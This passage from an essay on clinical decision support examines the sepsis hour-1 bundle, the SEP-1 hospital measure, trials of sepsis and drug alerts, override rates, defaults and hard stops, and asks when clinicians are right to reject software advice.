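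The people who wrote the bundle compared sepsis to the type of heart attack in which a clot blocks a coronary artery, which hospitals must also treat quickly. But a heart tracing can usually identify that kind of heart attack within minutes, and sepsis has no equivalent test. One objection MDedge listed was that an hour seems too short for such complex decisions. EMCrit, a website for emergency and intensive care doctors, argued that most emergency departments raise their compliance by putting anyone with the smallest sign of infection on the sepsis pathway, and predicted that the deadline would encourage this bad habit.

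There is a good case for some kind of deadline. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*, a 2026 review, notes that delays in recognising and treating sepsis have consistently been associated with worse organ failure and more deaths. The 2026 guideline panel still recommends antibiotics, ideally within an hour, for septic shock (sepsis with a dangerous fall in blood pressure) and for probable sepsis without shock, but it counts that hour from when staff recognise the condition. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, the panel suggests a rapid investigation first, with antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. If infection is unlikely, it suggests deferring antibiotics and watching the patient closely.

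### From a guideline to a hospital measure

The critics point out, for example, that the guideline behind the bundle's fluid step acknowledged how little evidence there was for the specific figure of 30 mL/kg. In 2021 the guideline panel downgraded the recommendation from strong to weak because the evidence was of low quality, according to the Quality Reporting Center (2022), which trains hospitals for Medicare. The 2026 panel kept it as a suggestion with low certainty. It added that clinicians should consider the individual patient when choosing the first volume and should reassess often, because too much or too little fluid can do harm.

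A computer needs a condition it can check and an action to take when the condition is met. For this step, the obvious rule is "if blood pressure is low or lactate is at least 4, order 30 mL/kg". The rule either fires or doesn't, so it can't convey "low certainty". It also can't include "consider the individual patient" unless somebody specifies which characteristics matter and the record contains them. The pre-filled order therefore shows the doctor the volume but omits the panel's uncertainty, which the guideline states.

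The critics are right that context is lost, but they blame automation too much. The campaign had already removed most of the context when it reduced the guideline to five steps, and a printed card listing those steps would leave out the same things. Designers can also write exceptions into software, as the insulin protocol's developers did when they revised their rules after overrides.

Financial incentives add pressure to follow the short version. In October 2015 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs federal health insurance in the United States, introduced a hospital measure called SEP-1, the share of sampled sepsis patients who received every step that applied to them on time. CMS never adopted the one-hour limit, and SEP-1 still uses limits of three and six hours. Checking one chart by hand involves 63 steps, according to HospiMedica's *AI System Enables Real-Time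 Sepsis Quality Assessment and Improves Adherence*.

At first, hospitals only had to report their results. According to Medisolv's *How to Prepare for CMS's New Sepsis Requirements*, an August 2023 rule added SEP-1 to a pay-for-performance programme, starting with fiscal year 2026. The programme withholds 2% of each hospital's base payments and redistributes the money according to scores. The American Hospital Association had objected before the rule was final, calling the measure "well-intentioned but flawed" in a letter that Brooks quotes. Sepsis Alliance, a patient advocacy group, defends SEP-1 as the only nationally standardised measure of whether patients receive timely sepsis care. Some infectious disease specialists would keep the measure but limit it to septic shock, because doctors are often unsure whether patients without shock have an infection.

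SEP-1 is still in force. In May 2026 the Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026) covered version 5.18a for hospitals in both the reporting and the payment programmes. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) lists the measures that CMS decided in July to remove, and SEP-1 is not among them. CMS also added a measure of how many sepsis patients return to hospital within 30 days, which will affect payments from fiscal year 2030. Unlike SEP-1, the new measure tracks what happens to patients and leaves doctors free to choose how to treat them.

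### A patient with heart failure

A hypothetical 70 kg man has heart failure, meaning his heart pumps too weakly. He arrives breathless with a slight fever, a systolic blood pressure of 86 and a lactate of 4.3. Under the bundle, he should receive 30 mL of fluid per kilogram, or 2,100 mL. His doctor hears crackles in both lungs and learns that he has gained three kilograms in a week.

His low blood pressure and raised lactate, the two readings that trigger the fluid step, have two plausible explanations. An infection may have widened his blood vessels, in which case fluid would help to fill them and raise his blood pressure. Or his heart may be failing further and pumping too little blood to his tissues, in which case two more litres could end up in his lungs.

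The doctor could give 500 mL and check the effect, or start a vasopressor early. She could also raise his legs, which sends blood back to the heart and shows whether more fluid would make it pump more. The 2026 panel suggests using such tests to guide fluid treatment, again with low certainty.

Heart failure in the record is not a sufficient reason to withhold fluid. If he does have septic shock, a doctor who is too cautious could also harm him, and the panel mentions heart failure only in its advice about fluid beyond the first 30 mL/kg. The crackles and the weight gain are better reasons because they are observations about this patient today, while heart failure is a diagnosis that worries doctors in general. The black stools of the woman with atrial fibrillation differed from her falls in a similar way.

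SEP-1 now allows for him, because a smaller volume counts as compliant if the doctor records the volume and a reason for it in a single note or order. The Quality Reporting Center (2024) lists heart failure, kidney failure and concern about fluid overload among the acceptable reasons. CMS introduced this exception after the panel downgraded its recommendation. It keeps *c*, the burden of departing from the recommendation, down to about one sentence. But a doctor who writes the volume in one place and the reason in another fails the measure even if the care was identical. A doctor also has to know that the exception exists, and an alert could easily mention it.

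Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, where software flagged possible sepsis in an elderly woman who had arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, an experienced nurse, to start fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys could not clear much extra fluid, and refused. The charge nurse told him to do it anyway because of the alert. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

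This is one side's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. It still clearly shows a warning turning into an order as it passed from the screen to the charge nurse to the bedside. The software had only flagged possible sepsis, and the hospital's protocol attached fluids to the flag. The doctor's choice of dopamine is less reassuring, because the guideline panel strongly recommends norepinephrine over dopamine as the first choice for septic shock, with high certainty. If the patient had septic shock, the doctor's override may have been right about the fluid and second best about the drug, so a screen that showed the evidence for both could have helped.

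### Trials of alerts and reminders

In *Electronic health record-based clinical decision support alert for severe sepsis*, Downing, Rolnick and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,123 adults on the ordinary wards of an academic hospital to usual care with or without an alert. The alert fired when a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and doctors' orders met criteria for severe sepsis.

Within three hours, doctors had ordered new antibiotics for 35% of the patients in the alert group and 37% of the others (p = 0.53). The groups did not differ in deaths, transfers to intensive care, stays longer than three days, or the proportion who received at least 30 mL/kg of fluid. Because the alert did not change treatment, the trial cannot show whether faster treatment would have helped. Perhaps the doctors already suspected sepsis in many of these patients, since their own orders were part of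 the criteria. The same doctors may also have treated patients in both groups, which would have reduced any difference.

False alarms are another problem. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, describes a screening score developed from six routine variables in 10,792 hospital stays, 339 of them with sepsis. The score ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it about 85% of the time. A score that accurate might catch 80% of sepsis cases while wrongly flagging about 27% of other patients. In those 10,792 stays, it would produce 271 correct alerts and about 2,800 false ones, or roughly ten false alerts for each correct one. This would be dangerous if each alert set off antibiotics and two litres of fluid. It may be acceptable if an alert only prompts a nurse to look at the patient, although staff who see many false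 alarms learn to dismiss them.

Leisman and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, tested automated pages about missing bundle steps. Patients entered the trial only after a clinician had acknowledged an alert and indicated that sepsis was likely, so the alert alone did not trigger the bundle. Software then checked for missing steps and could page the responsible clinician if a three-hour deadline was less than an hour away. The hospital switched these pages on and off in alternate weeks for a year, and the main analysis covered the 1,377 patients at risk of missing a step.

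The reminders made clinicians more likely to order all the steps on time (adjusted odds ratio 1.56). In the reminder weeks, 22.7% of patients received the complete bundle, compared with 17.1% in the other weeks, or about one extra patient for every 18 in the reminder group. Mortality was 8.4% with reminders and 8.3% without. Medicom's *Can information technology improve guideline adherence in sepsis care?* (2023) reports that admissions to intensive care and the need for a ventilator did not differ significantly either.

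The trial was much too small to detect any likely effect on deaths. The reminders brought complete care to only 5.6% of patients. If complete care lowers a patient's risk of dying by a quarter, from 8.3% to 6.2%, the reminders would lower mortality in the whole group by 0.056 × 2.1, or about 0.12 percentage points. A trial would need more than a million patients to detect that reliably. The result therefore doesn't show whether the bundle saves lives, but it does show that reminders are not an effective way to deliver it.

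Leisman and colleagues also found that about 69% of the patients had no positive culture from any site, and doctors stopped antibiotics early in about a third. Cultures can be negative in people who really are infected, so the early stopping is better evidence that the initial diagnosis was often wrong. Clinicians had judged sepsis likely in all of these patients. If experienced people are wrong this often at the start, they have good reason to keep reassessing and to distrust a rule that commits them to the whole treatment at once. But they also have good reason not to rely on their first impressions.

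### Order sets and deaths

The most favourable numbers come from a study of order sets, which are screens that gather the usual orders for a condition so that a doctor can place them together. *Order Set Usage is Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality* (Dale, Sanders and colleagues, 2023) examined the records of 104,662 patients with sepsis at 54 hospitals in one American health system. The order set included lactate tests, 30 mL/kg of fluid, a vasopressor for low blood pressure and help choosing antibiotics. Doctors used it for 55.5% of the patients and could select or leave out each order.

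Of the patients whose doctors used the order set, 9.7% died in hospital, compared with 16.0% of the others. After adjustment for age, severity of illness, COVID-19 and other factors, the odds ratio for death was 0.70 (confidence interval 0.66 to 0.73). If the order set caused all of the adjusted difference, it would lower a mortality of 16% to about 12% and save roughly one life for every 24 patients, a benefit that few drugs in intensive care match.

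Dale and colleagues expected the order set to work mainly by getting antibiotics to patients sooner and shortening the time they spent with low blood pressure. The median time to antibiotics was 54 minutes shorter. But they estimated that faster antibiotics explained 2.6% of the link between the order set and mortality, and that less time with low blood pressure explained 4.0%.

Some of the rest may come from other parts of the package, such as the order set's more frequent checks of vital signs and the dedicated sepsis nurses at some hospitals. But much of the rest probably reflects differences between the patients. Doctors open a sepsis order set only after recognising sepsis, so the comparison group includes patients whose sepsis nobody recognised until late. Among patients with COVID-19, mortality was 12.2 percentage points lower when doctors used the order set, even though it contained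 no orders specific to COVID-19. It is hard to believe that general sepsis care had so large an effect on a viral illness.

Differences of this kind have already misled people about SEP-1. In *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, Rhee, Train and colleagues studied 590 patients at four teaching hospitals, of whom 335 received compliant care. The apparent benefit of compliance shrank as they adjusted for more differences between patients. The odds ratio for death with compliant care was 0.71 after they adjusted for age, other illnesses and the source of infection, 0.86 after they added severity, and 1.08 after they added signs that the case was complicated. Becker's reported that patients whose care failed the measure were more likely to have arrived without a fever or to need a bedside procedure. Such patients are harder to diagnose and treat quickly, and may be more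 likely to die whatever the doctor does. The confidence interval for the final odds ratio was 0.61 to 1.91, so the study cannot rule out a real benefit.

Ford (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, reviewed the research on SEP-1 and mortality and did not find convincing evidence of a benefit. The paper also cites a 2019 review in which bundles focused on antibiotics and fluid were associated with lower mortality, regardless of when the antibiotics were given or how much fluid was used. If that is right, giving patients these treatments matters more than meeting the bundle's exact targets for timing and volume. But none of the studies in the 2019 review had a low risk of bias.

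Hospitals can still use software to raise their scores. HospiMedica describes a system at the University of California San Diego in which a language model checks charts against SEP-1, often during the patient's care. Emergency department leaders validate the results before passing feedback to the treating team. Compliance improved, according to a study published in June 2026. The system saves much chart review, but a higher score is poor evidence that more patients survive.

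### When to start treatment

Developers train alerts that predict sepsis on past cases, which requires defining when sepsis began in each one. Many use Sepsis-3, a 2016 definition that combines suspected infection with signs of organ failure. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, tested whether clinicians would act at that time. They gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time (confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

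Suppose the definition puts the onset of sepsis at 17:00 and the software warns at 13:00. Its developers would count this as a successful warning, four hours early. The average clinician in the survey would have started treatment at 10:00, so a doctor who waited for the alert would treat this patient three hours later than that.

The survey probably exaggerates the gap. All eight cases were real sepsis, and clinicians reading about a patient on a screen don't have to worry about giving unnecessary antibiotics. On a ward, the same readiness to treat would also lead to antibiotics for people with no infection. Still, the problem comes from the choice of what to predict, so a more accurate model trained on the same onset times would have the same problem. Weissman and colleagues would prefer that developers predict outcomes that match the decisions clinicians face.

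Doctors also differ in how soon they treat sepsis. *Physician Variation in Early Sepsis Management* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,180 patients whom 88 emergency physicians treated at four Utah hospitals between 2013 and 2017. For a typical patient, the estimated average time from arrival to the first antimicrobial drug ranged from about 146 to 222 minutes, depending on the doctor. This is the kind of variation that Morris complained about in intensive care, although the individual doctor accounted for only 5.1% of the variation in timing.

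The faster doctors did not give more unnecessary treatment. Overall, 8.5% of the patients had no infection, and the odds of this were no higher for the faster doctors' patients. This is a serious argument for pushing doctors to act sooner, because the usual objection is that speed leads to overtreatment. However, these doctors were fast by habit, and doctors who rush to meet a deadline may make different mistakes. The study also did not cover patients whom doctors never treated for infection.

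Peltan and colleagues also interviewed 18 of the physicians in 2022 and 2023, half from the fastest quarter and half from the slowest. Most of them liked having protocols. One said that the sepsis bundle put everything on one page, where it was easy to "click what I don't want". Another loved the bundles because it was hard to keep up with research on every condition, and trusted whoever maintained the bundles to keep up with it. Others complained that bundles treat every patient alike, or draw staff to a patient who doesn't need them and away from others who do.

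One physician, who felt like "Jekyll and Hyde" about the subject, liked the bundle of tests but found the treatment recommendations frustrating when the diagnosis was uncertain. It seems reasonable to distinguish between tests and treatment in this way. An unnecessary lactate test costs little and gives the doctor information, while unnecessary fluid can harm a patient like the man with heart failure.

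The slower doctors were slightly more likely to reason step by step through an algorithm and tended to see themselves as cogs in a system they could not change. The faster ones told nurses early what they were worried about and started several tasks at once. With only 18 interviews, held years after the treatment times were recorded, it is uncertain whether these habits explain the difference in speed. But delays often came after the doctor had decided on treatment, while the antibiotic was still in the pharmacy or the nurse was busy with someone else, and another alert to the doctor would not shorten those delays.

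## Drug alerts, defaults and the meaning of an override

Doctors see drug alerts more often than sepsis alerts because software can check every prescription they write. Hospitals and researchers usually judge drug alerts by the override rate, the percentage that clinicians dismiss.

Calling an override rate too high assumes that the alerts were right. In 2006, *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support* described override rates of 54% to 91% as "disturbingly high". The researchers accepted that overriding is sometimes correct, such as when a patient has already taken the drug without trouble. But they took earlier studies to show that almost all the dismissed alerts were true positives, and that most observers would consider ignoring them bad practice. This reasoning treats an override as a lapse unless shown otherwise, which is close to the technician-executor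 model.

### What happens when an alert fires

When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's recorded drugs, allergies, age and test results, and shows an alert if these match the conditions of a rule. For example, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* tested a pop-up for patients who had acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and an active prescription for a drug on the researchers' list. The pop-up appeared when a clinician opened the patient's order screen, and each clinician saw it at most once in 24 hours. It showed the trend in the patient's creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, named the drugs, and linked to the screen for stopping them. For patients in the control group, the software logged the alert without showing it, so the researchers could compare similar patients.

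When a drug alert appears, the clinician can usually cancel the order, change it or keep it. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviews the common alert designs. Some pop-ups have a shortcut for the likely correction, such as a button that reduces a dose from 50 mg to 25 mg. Others make the clinician choose a reason from a list or type one before keeping the order.

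Override rates depend on how overrides are counted. The simplest method is to count clicks. If a doctor dismisses a warning about warfarin, an anticoagulant, and lowers the dose an hour later, this method records an override, while a search of the patient's chart would show that the doctor took the advice. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that used both methods, and the chart searches gave acceptance rates about twice as high. In one study, acceptance was 18% by clicks and 47% by chart, so the same doctors' override rate was either 82% or 53%.

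Counts of overrides can also err in the doctors' favour. One of the most common reasons doctors give for keeping an order is "will monitor", and some researchers have counted that answer as accepting the alert. Hussain and colleagues cite a study that checked the charts and found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of these cases.

### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) gives the most recent pooled estimate, which is that clinicians override 79.8% of alerts about interactions between drugs (confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). A smaller meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%. Both averages cover very different hospitals and rules.

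Estimates of the share of these overrides that are inappropriate vary far more, from 3.2% to over 90% in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, shows that the share depends heavily on the type of alert. In one outpatient study, reviewers judged 92% of the overrides of drug allergy alerts appropriate, but only 12% of the overrides of interaction alerts. Doctors are unlikely to have been that much more careless about interactions than about allergies, so the alerts probably differed in quality, or the reviewers applied stricter standards to one kind.

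How many overrides are judged appropriate could depend heavily on the reviewers' standards. Reviewers in one intensive care study judged none of the interaction overrides appropriate, while reviewers in another approved 84%. Reviewers within the same study nearly always agreed, but they used the same criteria, so their agreement shows only that they applied those criteria consistently. They mostly checked whether the doctor's reason was acceptable under guidelines and fitted the chart, and a reason such as "will monitor" could pass.

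Good evidence shows that some overrides hurt people. Five of the 23 studies looked at adverse drug effects, and all five reported more after inappropriate overrides. It is less clear that the alerts prevent much harm overall. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review that searched for studies up to the end of 2024, calls their effect on patients unproven. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes.

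The same alert can have very different override rates in different departments. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a warning for patients whose genes make them slow to break down some common painkillers. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% of these warnings and rheumatologists overrode 57%. Patients' medication histories may explain this difference better than carelessness among rheumatologists. Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 37 of 949, or about 4%, when the patient had not. Rheumatologists probably see many patients who have taken these drugs for years. Previous use does not prove that a drug is safe for someone, but it is relevant, and clinicians seem to have taken it into account.

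Other overrides involve no judgement. Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts because so many have been irrelevant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become automatic, so that clinicians also miss alerts that could have prevented harm. A doctor who closes a pop-up without reading it is neither following a procedure nor making a decision. Critics of the technician-executor model therefore can't treat a high override rate as a sign of independent thinking.

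### Two alerts with the same override rate

Two hypothetical alerts show how little the rate reveals. Each fires 1,000 times in a year, and doctors override each of them 900 times.

One alert warns against giving amoxicillin to patients with a recorded penicillin allergy. Most of these records are wrong, because somebody entered an upset stomach as an allergy years ago. Doctors ask the patients what happened, and nearly always keep the order when it is safe. The other alert warns against giving trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, to patients on warfarin, because the combination makes bleeding much more likely. In 700 cases another antibiotic would have worked just as well. Doctors in a hurry click "will monitor" and rarely order the blood test.

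| | Amoxicillin alert | Warfarin alert |
|---|---|---|
| Times fired | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases where following it was best for the patient | 50 | 700 |
| Times doctors followed it in those cases | 48 | 100 |
| Times doctors followed it needlessly | 52 | 0 |
| Overrides | 900 | 900 |
| Mistaken overrides | 2 | 600 |

Let *p* be the share of alerts that the doctor ought to follow, *f* the share of those that the doctor does follow, and *r* the share of the remaining alerts that the doctor overrides. The override rate is then

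*R* = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*r*.

For the amoxicillin alert, *p* is 0.05, *f* is 0.96 and *r* is about 0.95. For the warfarin alert, *p* is 0.7, *f* is about 0.14 and *r* is 1. Both give *R* = 0.9. A hospital that knows only *R* has one equation with three unknowns, so it has to read a sample of charts to work out whether the rule or the prescribing needs to change.

The amoxicillin alert needs better allergy records, whereas the warfarin alert needs to be harder to ignore. If the hospital responded to both rates by blocking the orders, it would delay amoxicillin for 950 patients who could safely take it.

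Some real alerts have a very low *p* because they fire at the wrong point in the working day. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that reminded doctors to verify the drugs a patient took before coming into hospital. Pharmacists had to do their part first, but the alert also fired when a doctor opened the drug list before they had done it. More often, an alert is accurate but not useful. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most of one system's alerts were correct in content, but many did not matter for the patient concerned.

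Clinicians can also be wrong to accept an alert, and an override rate doesn't count those mistakes. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert about high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. The alert included a prechecked order for a drug. Clinicians overrode more than half of the alerts, usually because they wanted to repeat the blood pressure reading, look at the chart or talk to the patient first. These are good reasons to wait. But one patient later wrote to ask why losartan, a blood pressure drug they had never taken, was on their list of current medicines. The doctor replied that there might have been a misunderstanding and removed the drug from the chart.

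### Information and defaults

*Designing Nudges for Success in Health Care* (Harrison and Patel, 2020) ranks the ways a hospital can try to change doctors' prescribing by how strongly they influence the doctor. Information, such as an email comparing a doctor's prescribing with that of colleagues, is near the bottom. Prompts that make the doctor choose rank higher, and defaults, which take effect unless the doctor changes them, rank above those.

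One example shows two levels of pressure on the same decision. Zoledronate and denosumab protect bone in people with cancer and cost about $215 and $26,000 a year, respectively. At some practices in the University of Pennsylvania's health system, leaders endorsed the cheaper drug and clinicians received regular feedback on their prescribing. The probability of choosing zoledronate rose by 26% compared with usual care. At other practices, clinicians also had to justify denosumab to the pharmacy, and the probability rose by 44.9%. The analysis was retrospective, so the practices may have differed in other ways.

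Defaults can have very large effects. When one health system changed its order screen so that prescriptions defaulted to the generic drug unless the doctor opted out, generic prescribing rose from 75.3% to 98.4%. *Details Matter* mentions another case where the rate rose from 40% to 96% in one month. These are before-and-after figures, but few other causes could produce such a large change so quickly.

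The generic default is also the easiest nudge to defend. A generic has the same active ingredient as the brand, so doctors who typed the brand name usually did so out of habit. The expected benefit *b* of departing from the default is close to zero for nearly all patients, and the burden *c* is one click, so the few who need a particular brand can still get it.

Harrison and Patel would use defaults where clinicians and patients have only weak preferences and guidelines clearly support the default. The pre-filled apixaban order for the woman with atrial fibrillation doesn't meet this standard, because she may care a great deal about how a stroke compares with a bleed. The blood pressure alert is somewhat reassuring about such cases, because clinicians who placed the prechecked order signed it only about a third of the time. Defaults are apparently much weaker when doctors have something to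 think about.

The record for nudges in general is more modest. *Nudge strategies to improve healthcare providers' implementation of evidence-based guidelines* (Yoong, Hall and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 42 randomised trials with 57 outcomes. Clinicians' behaviour moved in the intended direction for 86% of the outcomes, and 53% of those changes were statistically significant, so about 26 of the 57 outcomes improved significantly. The trials differed too much to combine, so the researchers counted results, which gives a small trial the same weight as a large one. Many trials also tested a nudge together with other measures, so the nudge may not account for all of the improvement.

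### Interruptive alerts

Pop-ups put more pressure on a doctor than an email does, because the doctor must respond before continuing work, but they often achieve little. In *Interruptive Electronic Alerts for Choosing Wisely Recommendations*, Ho, Aikens and colleagues (2022) ran randomised trials of five pop-ups based on recommendations from Choosing Wisely, an American campaign against unnecessary tests and treatments. The alerts covered, for example, vitamin D tests and prostate-specific antigen (PSA) tests for prostate cancer. Each alert appeared in five outpatient clinics and not in five others.

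None of the alerts detectably reduced the unwanted orders. The median difference between the groups ranged from 0.04 to 0.40 orders per 100 patients. With only ten clinics in each comparison, the trials could have missed a small benefit. A later analysis found that doctors who received the PSA alert were much less likely to trigger it again than doctors at the control clinics (rate ratio 0.12). These doctors may have learned something from the alert, but the researchers had not planned this analysis, and they reported such an effect for only one of the five alerts.

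Hussain and colleagues found that prescribers were least likely to accept alerts in the usual design, a pop-up that interrupts them. Ranking alerts by danger, adding shortcuts and requiring prescribers to give reasons did not clearly help. Sending some alerts to pharmacists did help, perhaps because doctors more readily accept advice from a colleague who has already filtered it. In a similar example from Harrison and Patel, an alert to doctors raised flu vaccination by 6.6%. A later version went to medical assistants, who asked patients at check-in and prepared the order, and it raised vaccination by 9.5%.

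More forceful alerts do change orders. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a 2026 study of a specialist hospital, reports that reminders stopped 0.99% of questionable prescriptions, warnings 54.2% and mandatory alerts 96.9%. The hospital used different alert levels for different problems, so forcefulness may not explain the whole gap. The figures also don't measure how many prescriptions the system was right to stop.

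### A trial that ended early

A hard stop is an alert that blocks an order until the clinician changes it or obtains permission. In 2006 and 2007, Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert that was close to a hard stop, for the combination of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, at two Philadelphia hospitals. They published the results in 2010. Pharmacists at the main hospital already telephoned clinicians who prescribed the two drugs together, but some clinicians kept doing so.

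The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly resident physicians, to the new alert or to the usual phone calls. The alert called the combination "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*). A clinician who thought the patient did had to call the pharmacy. Clinicians could get past the alert without calling only by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing one particular kind of pneumonia, which they did just seven times.

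The main measure was whether the clinician refrained from reordering the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians refrained after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the control group when the alert would have fired. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined.

The trial stopped early because four patients in the alert group did not get treatment they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it preventively. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The alerts had involved 52 patients. Before the trial, the hospital's ethics board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether it was fair to withhold it from the control group.

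The measure of success deserves as much attention as the delays, because it rested on the assumption that the alert was right. Clinicians who did not reorder the drug counted as successes, even if they had given up on an antibiotic that the patient urgently needed. The researchers discovered the problem only because they had separately planned to check for delayed treatment each month.

The trial shows that clinicians often give way to a hard stop even when they have a good reason not to. In the earlier terms, having to phone the pharmacy during a busy shift made *c* high enough to exceed some substantial values of *b*. The trial did not show that the alert did more harm than good. Strom and Schinnar report that the four patients' records contained no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and nobody had counted the bleeds that the alert may have prevented.

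Hard stops make more sense when wrongly blocking an order does little harm. A patient can usually do without a duplicate blood test, for example. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital that made doctors call the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They called after only 3% of the alerts, and the hospital avoided costs of about $184,000 over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone. Hard stops also suit orders that are almost never right. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom gave the example of prescribing a pregnant woman isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. He added that researchers have shown very few of the millions of possible drug interactions to matter clinically.

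### Why physicians rejected a pneumonia tool's advice

Developers at Intermountain Healthcare, a hospital group in Utah and Idaho, treated rejections as a way to learn about their software. *CDS in a Learning Health Care System* (2019) reports a year's use of ePneumonia, a tool for emergency physicians at four hospitals. The tool estimated each patient's chance of having pneumonia from vital signs, laboratory results and the text of chest imaging reports, and alerted the physician if the chance was above 40%. If the physician agreed that pneumonia was likely, the tool calculated the risk of death within 30 days, then recommended where to treat the patient (at home, on a ward or in intensive care) and which antibiotics to use. A physician who rejected a recommendation could pick a reason from a menu or type one.

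Physicians rejected 16% of the 1,722 recommendations about where to treat the patient, and 7% of the 1,507 about antibiotics. They were most reluctant to send people home, and rejected that advice 24% of the time. Of those who rejected a recommendation about where to treat the patient, 53% typed an explanation, although the developers had expected busy physicians to use the menu.

Many explanations involved facts missing from the tool's data. Some patients were homeless or had no way of getting follow-up care, and others were too frail to manage alone. The most common reason chosen from the menu for rejecting an antibiotic was an allergy that the software had missed. The records also often listed allergies that patients did not have, as in the amoxicillin example, where nausea was entered as a penicillin allergy. The developers have since worked on how the software extracts allergy information.

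Other explanations exposed problems that more data would not fix. Some physicians thought the patient had another illness, either instead of pneumonia or alongside it, and a tool that starts from a diagnosis of pneumonia cannot allow for this. The tool also predicted the wrong thing for one of its main decisions, whether to send a patient home. It estimated the risk of dying within 30 days, while the physician needs to know how likely the patient is to get worse after leaving. The two risks are related, but a homeless man with mild pneumonia may have a low risk of death and still do badly on the street.

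When physicians rejected the tool's advice on where to treat a patient, 84% of the time they chose more intensive care than it recommended. Some of these choices were surely sound, and some probably reflected ordinary caution. The developers had hoped the tool would reduce admissions of low-risk patients, but it did not. They also warned that people may not know their real reasons for rejecting advice, and that "this patient is different" is easier to write than "I was unsure". The study did not track how these patients fared.

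Physicians who rejected advice may still have valued the tool. Physicians who rated it as more useful accepted its antibiotic recommendations more often, but its recommendations about where to treat patients less often. This pattern comes from only 58 physicians, but it would make sense if they valued the tool for gathering facts and preferred to decide on admission themselves.

Dean, Vines and colleagues (2022) tested a later version of the approach in a larger trial, *A Pragmatic, Stepped-Wedge, Cluster-controlled Clinical Trial of Real-Time Pneumonia Clinical Decision Support*. They introduced the tool at 16 community hospitals in stages, so that hospitals still waiting served as a comparison. According to *Non-antimicrobial interventions in recovery from community-acquired pneumonia in adults*, deaths within 30 days were lower with the tool (adjusted odds ratio 0.62, confidence interval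 0.49 to 0.79). Patients also got their first antibiotic sooner, and decisions about treating patients at home improved. Hospitals that start at different times can differ for other reasons, so the true effect may be smaller. Still, this is much better evidence of benefit than most drug alerts have.

### When nudging is fair to doctors

Defenders of nudging point out that patients often miss care that nobody objects to giving them. Harrison and Patel cite a programme that used the record system to find patients eligible for cardiac rehabilitation and fill in their referral forms. Referrals rose from 15% to 85%. Cardiologists had probably not considered and rejected rehabilitation for most of these patients; they were busy, and the form was a nuisance. Patel founded a behaviour-change consulting firm, so he has an interest in the subject, but the example is strong.

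The critics argue that this approach treats a doctor's disagreement as a fault to correct, much as talk of "non-compliant" patients does. The theory behind nudging partly supports them. Yoong and colleagues say that nudges work on biases and habits, below the level of deliberate reasoning, and should help people act on values they already hold. If so, nudging suits doctors who agree with the guideline but forget it and has little to offer those who have considered it and disagree, yet the software usually cannot distinguish between them.

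Hospitals can find out by asking doctors. In a trial of a default that removed daily imaging from palliative radiotherapy, the researchers first met all the radiation oncologists at the university to discuss the guidelines, told them about the default, and then collected their comments. Daily imaging fell by 18.6%. The criticism that disagreement is treated as a fault does not apply to that project, because the doctors had a chance to disagree before the default took effect and could still change any order. It applies much better to the Philadelphia alert, and to any hospital that ranks its doctors by override rate without reading their reasons.

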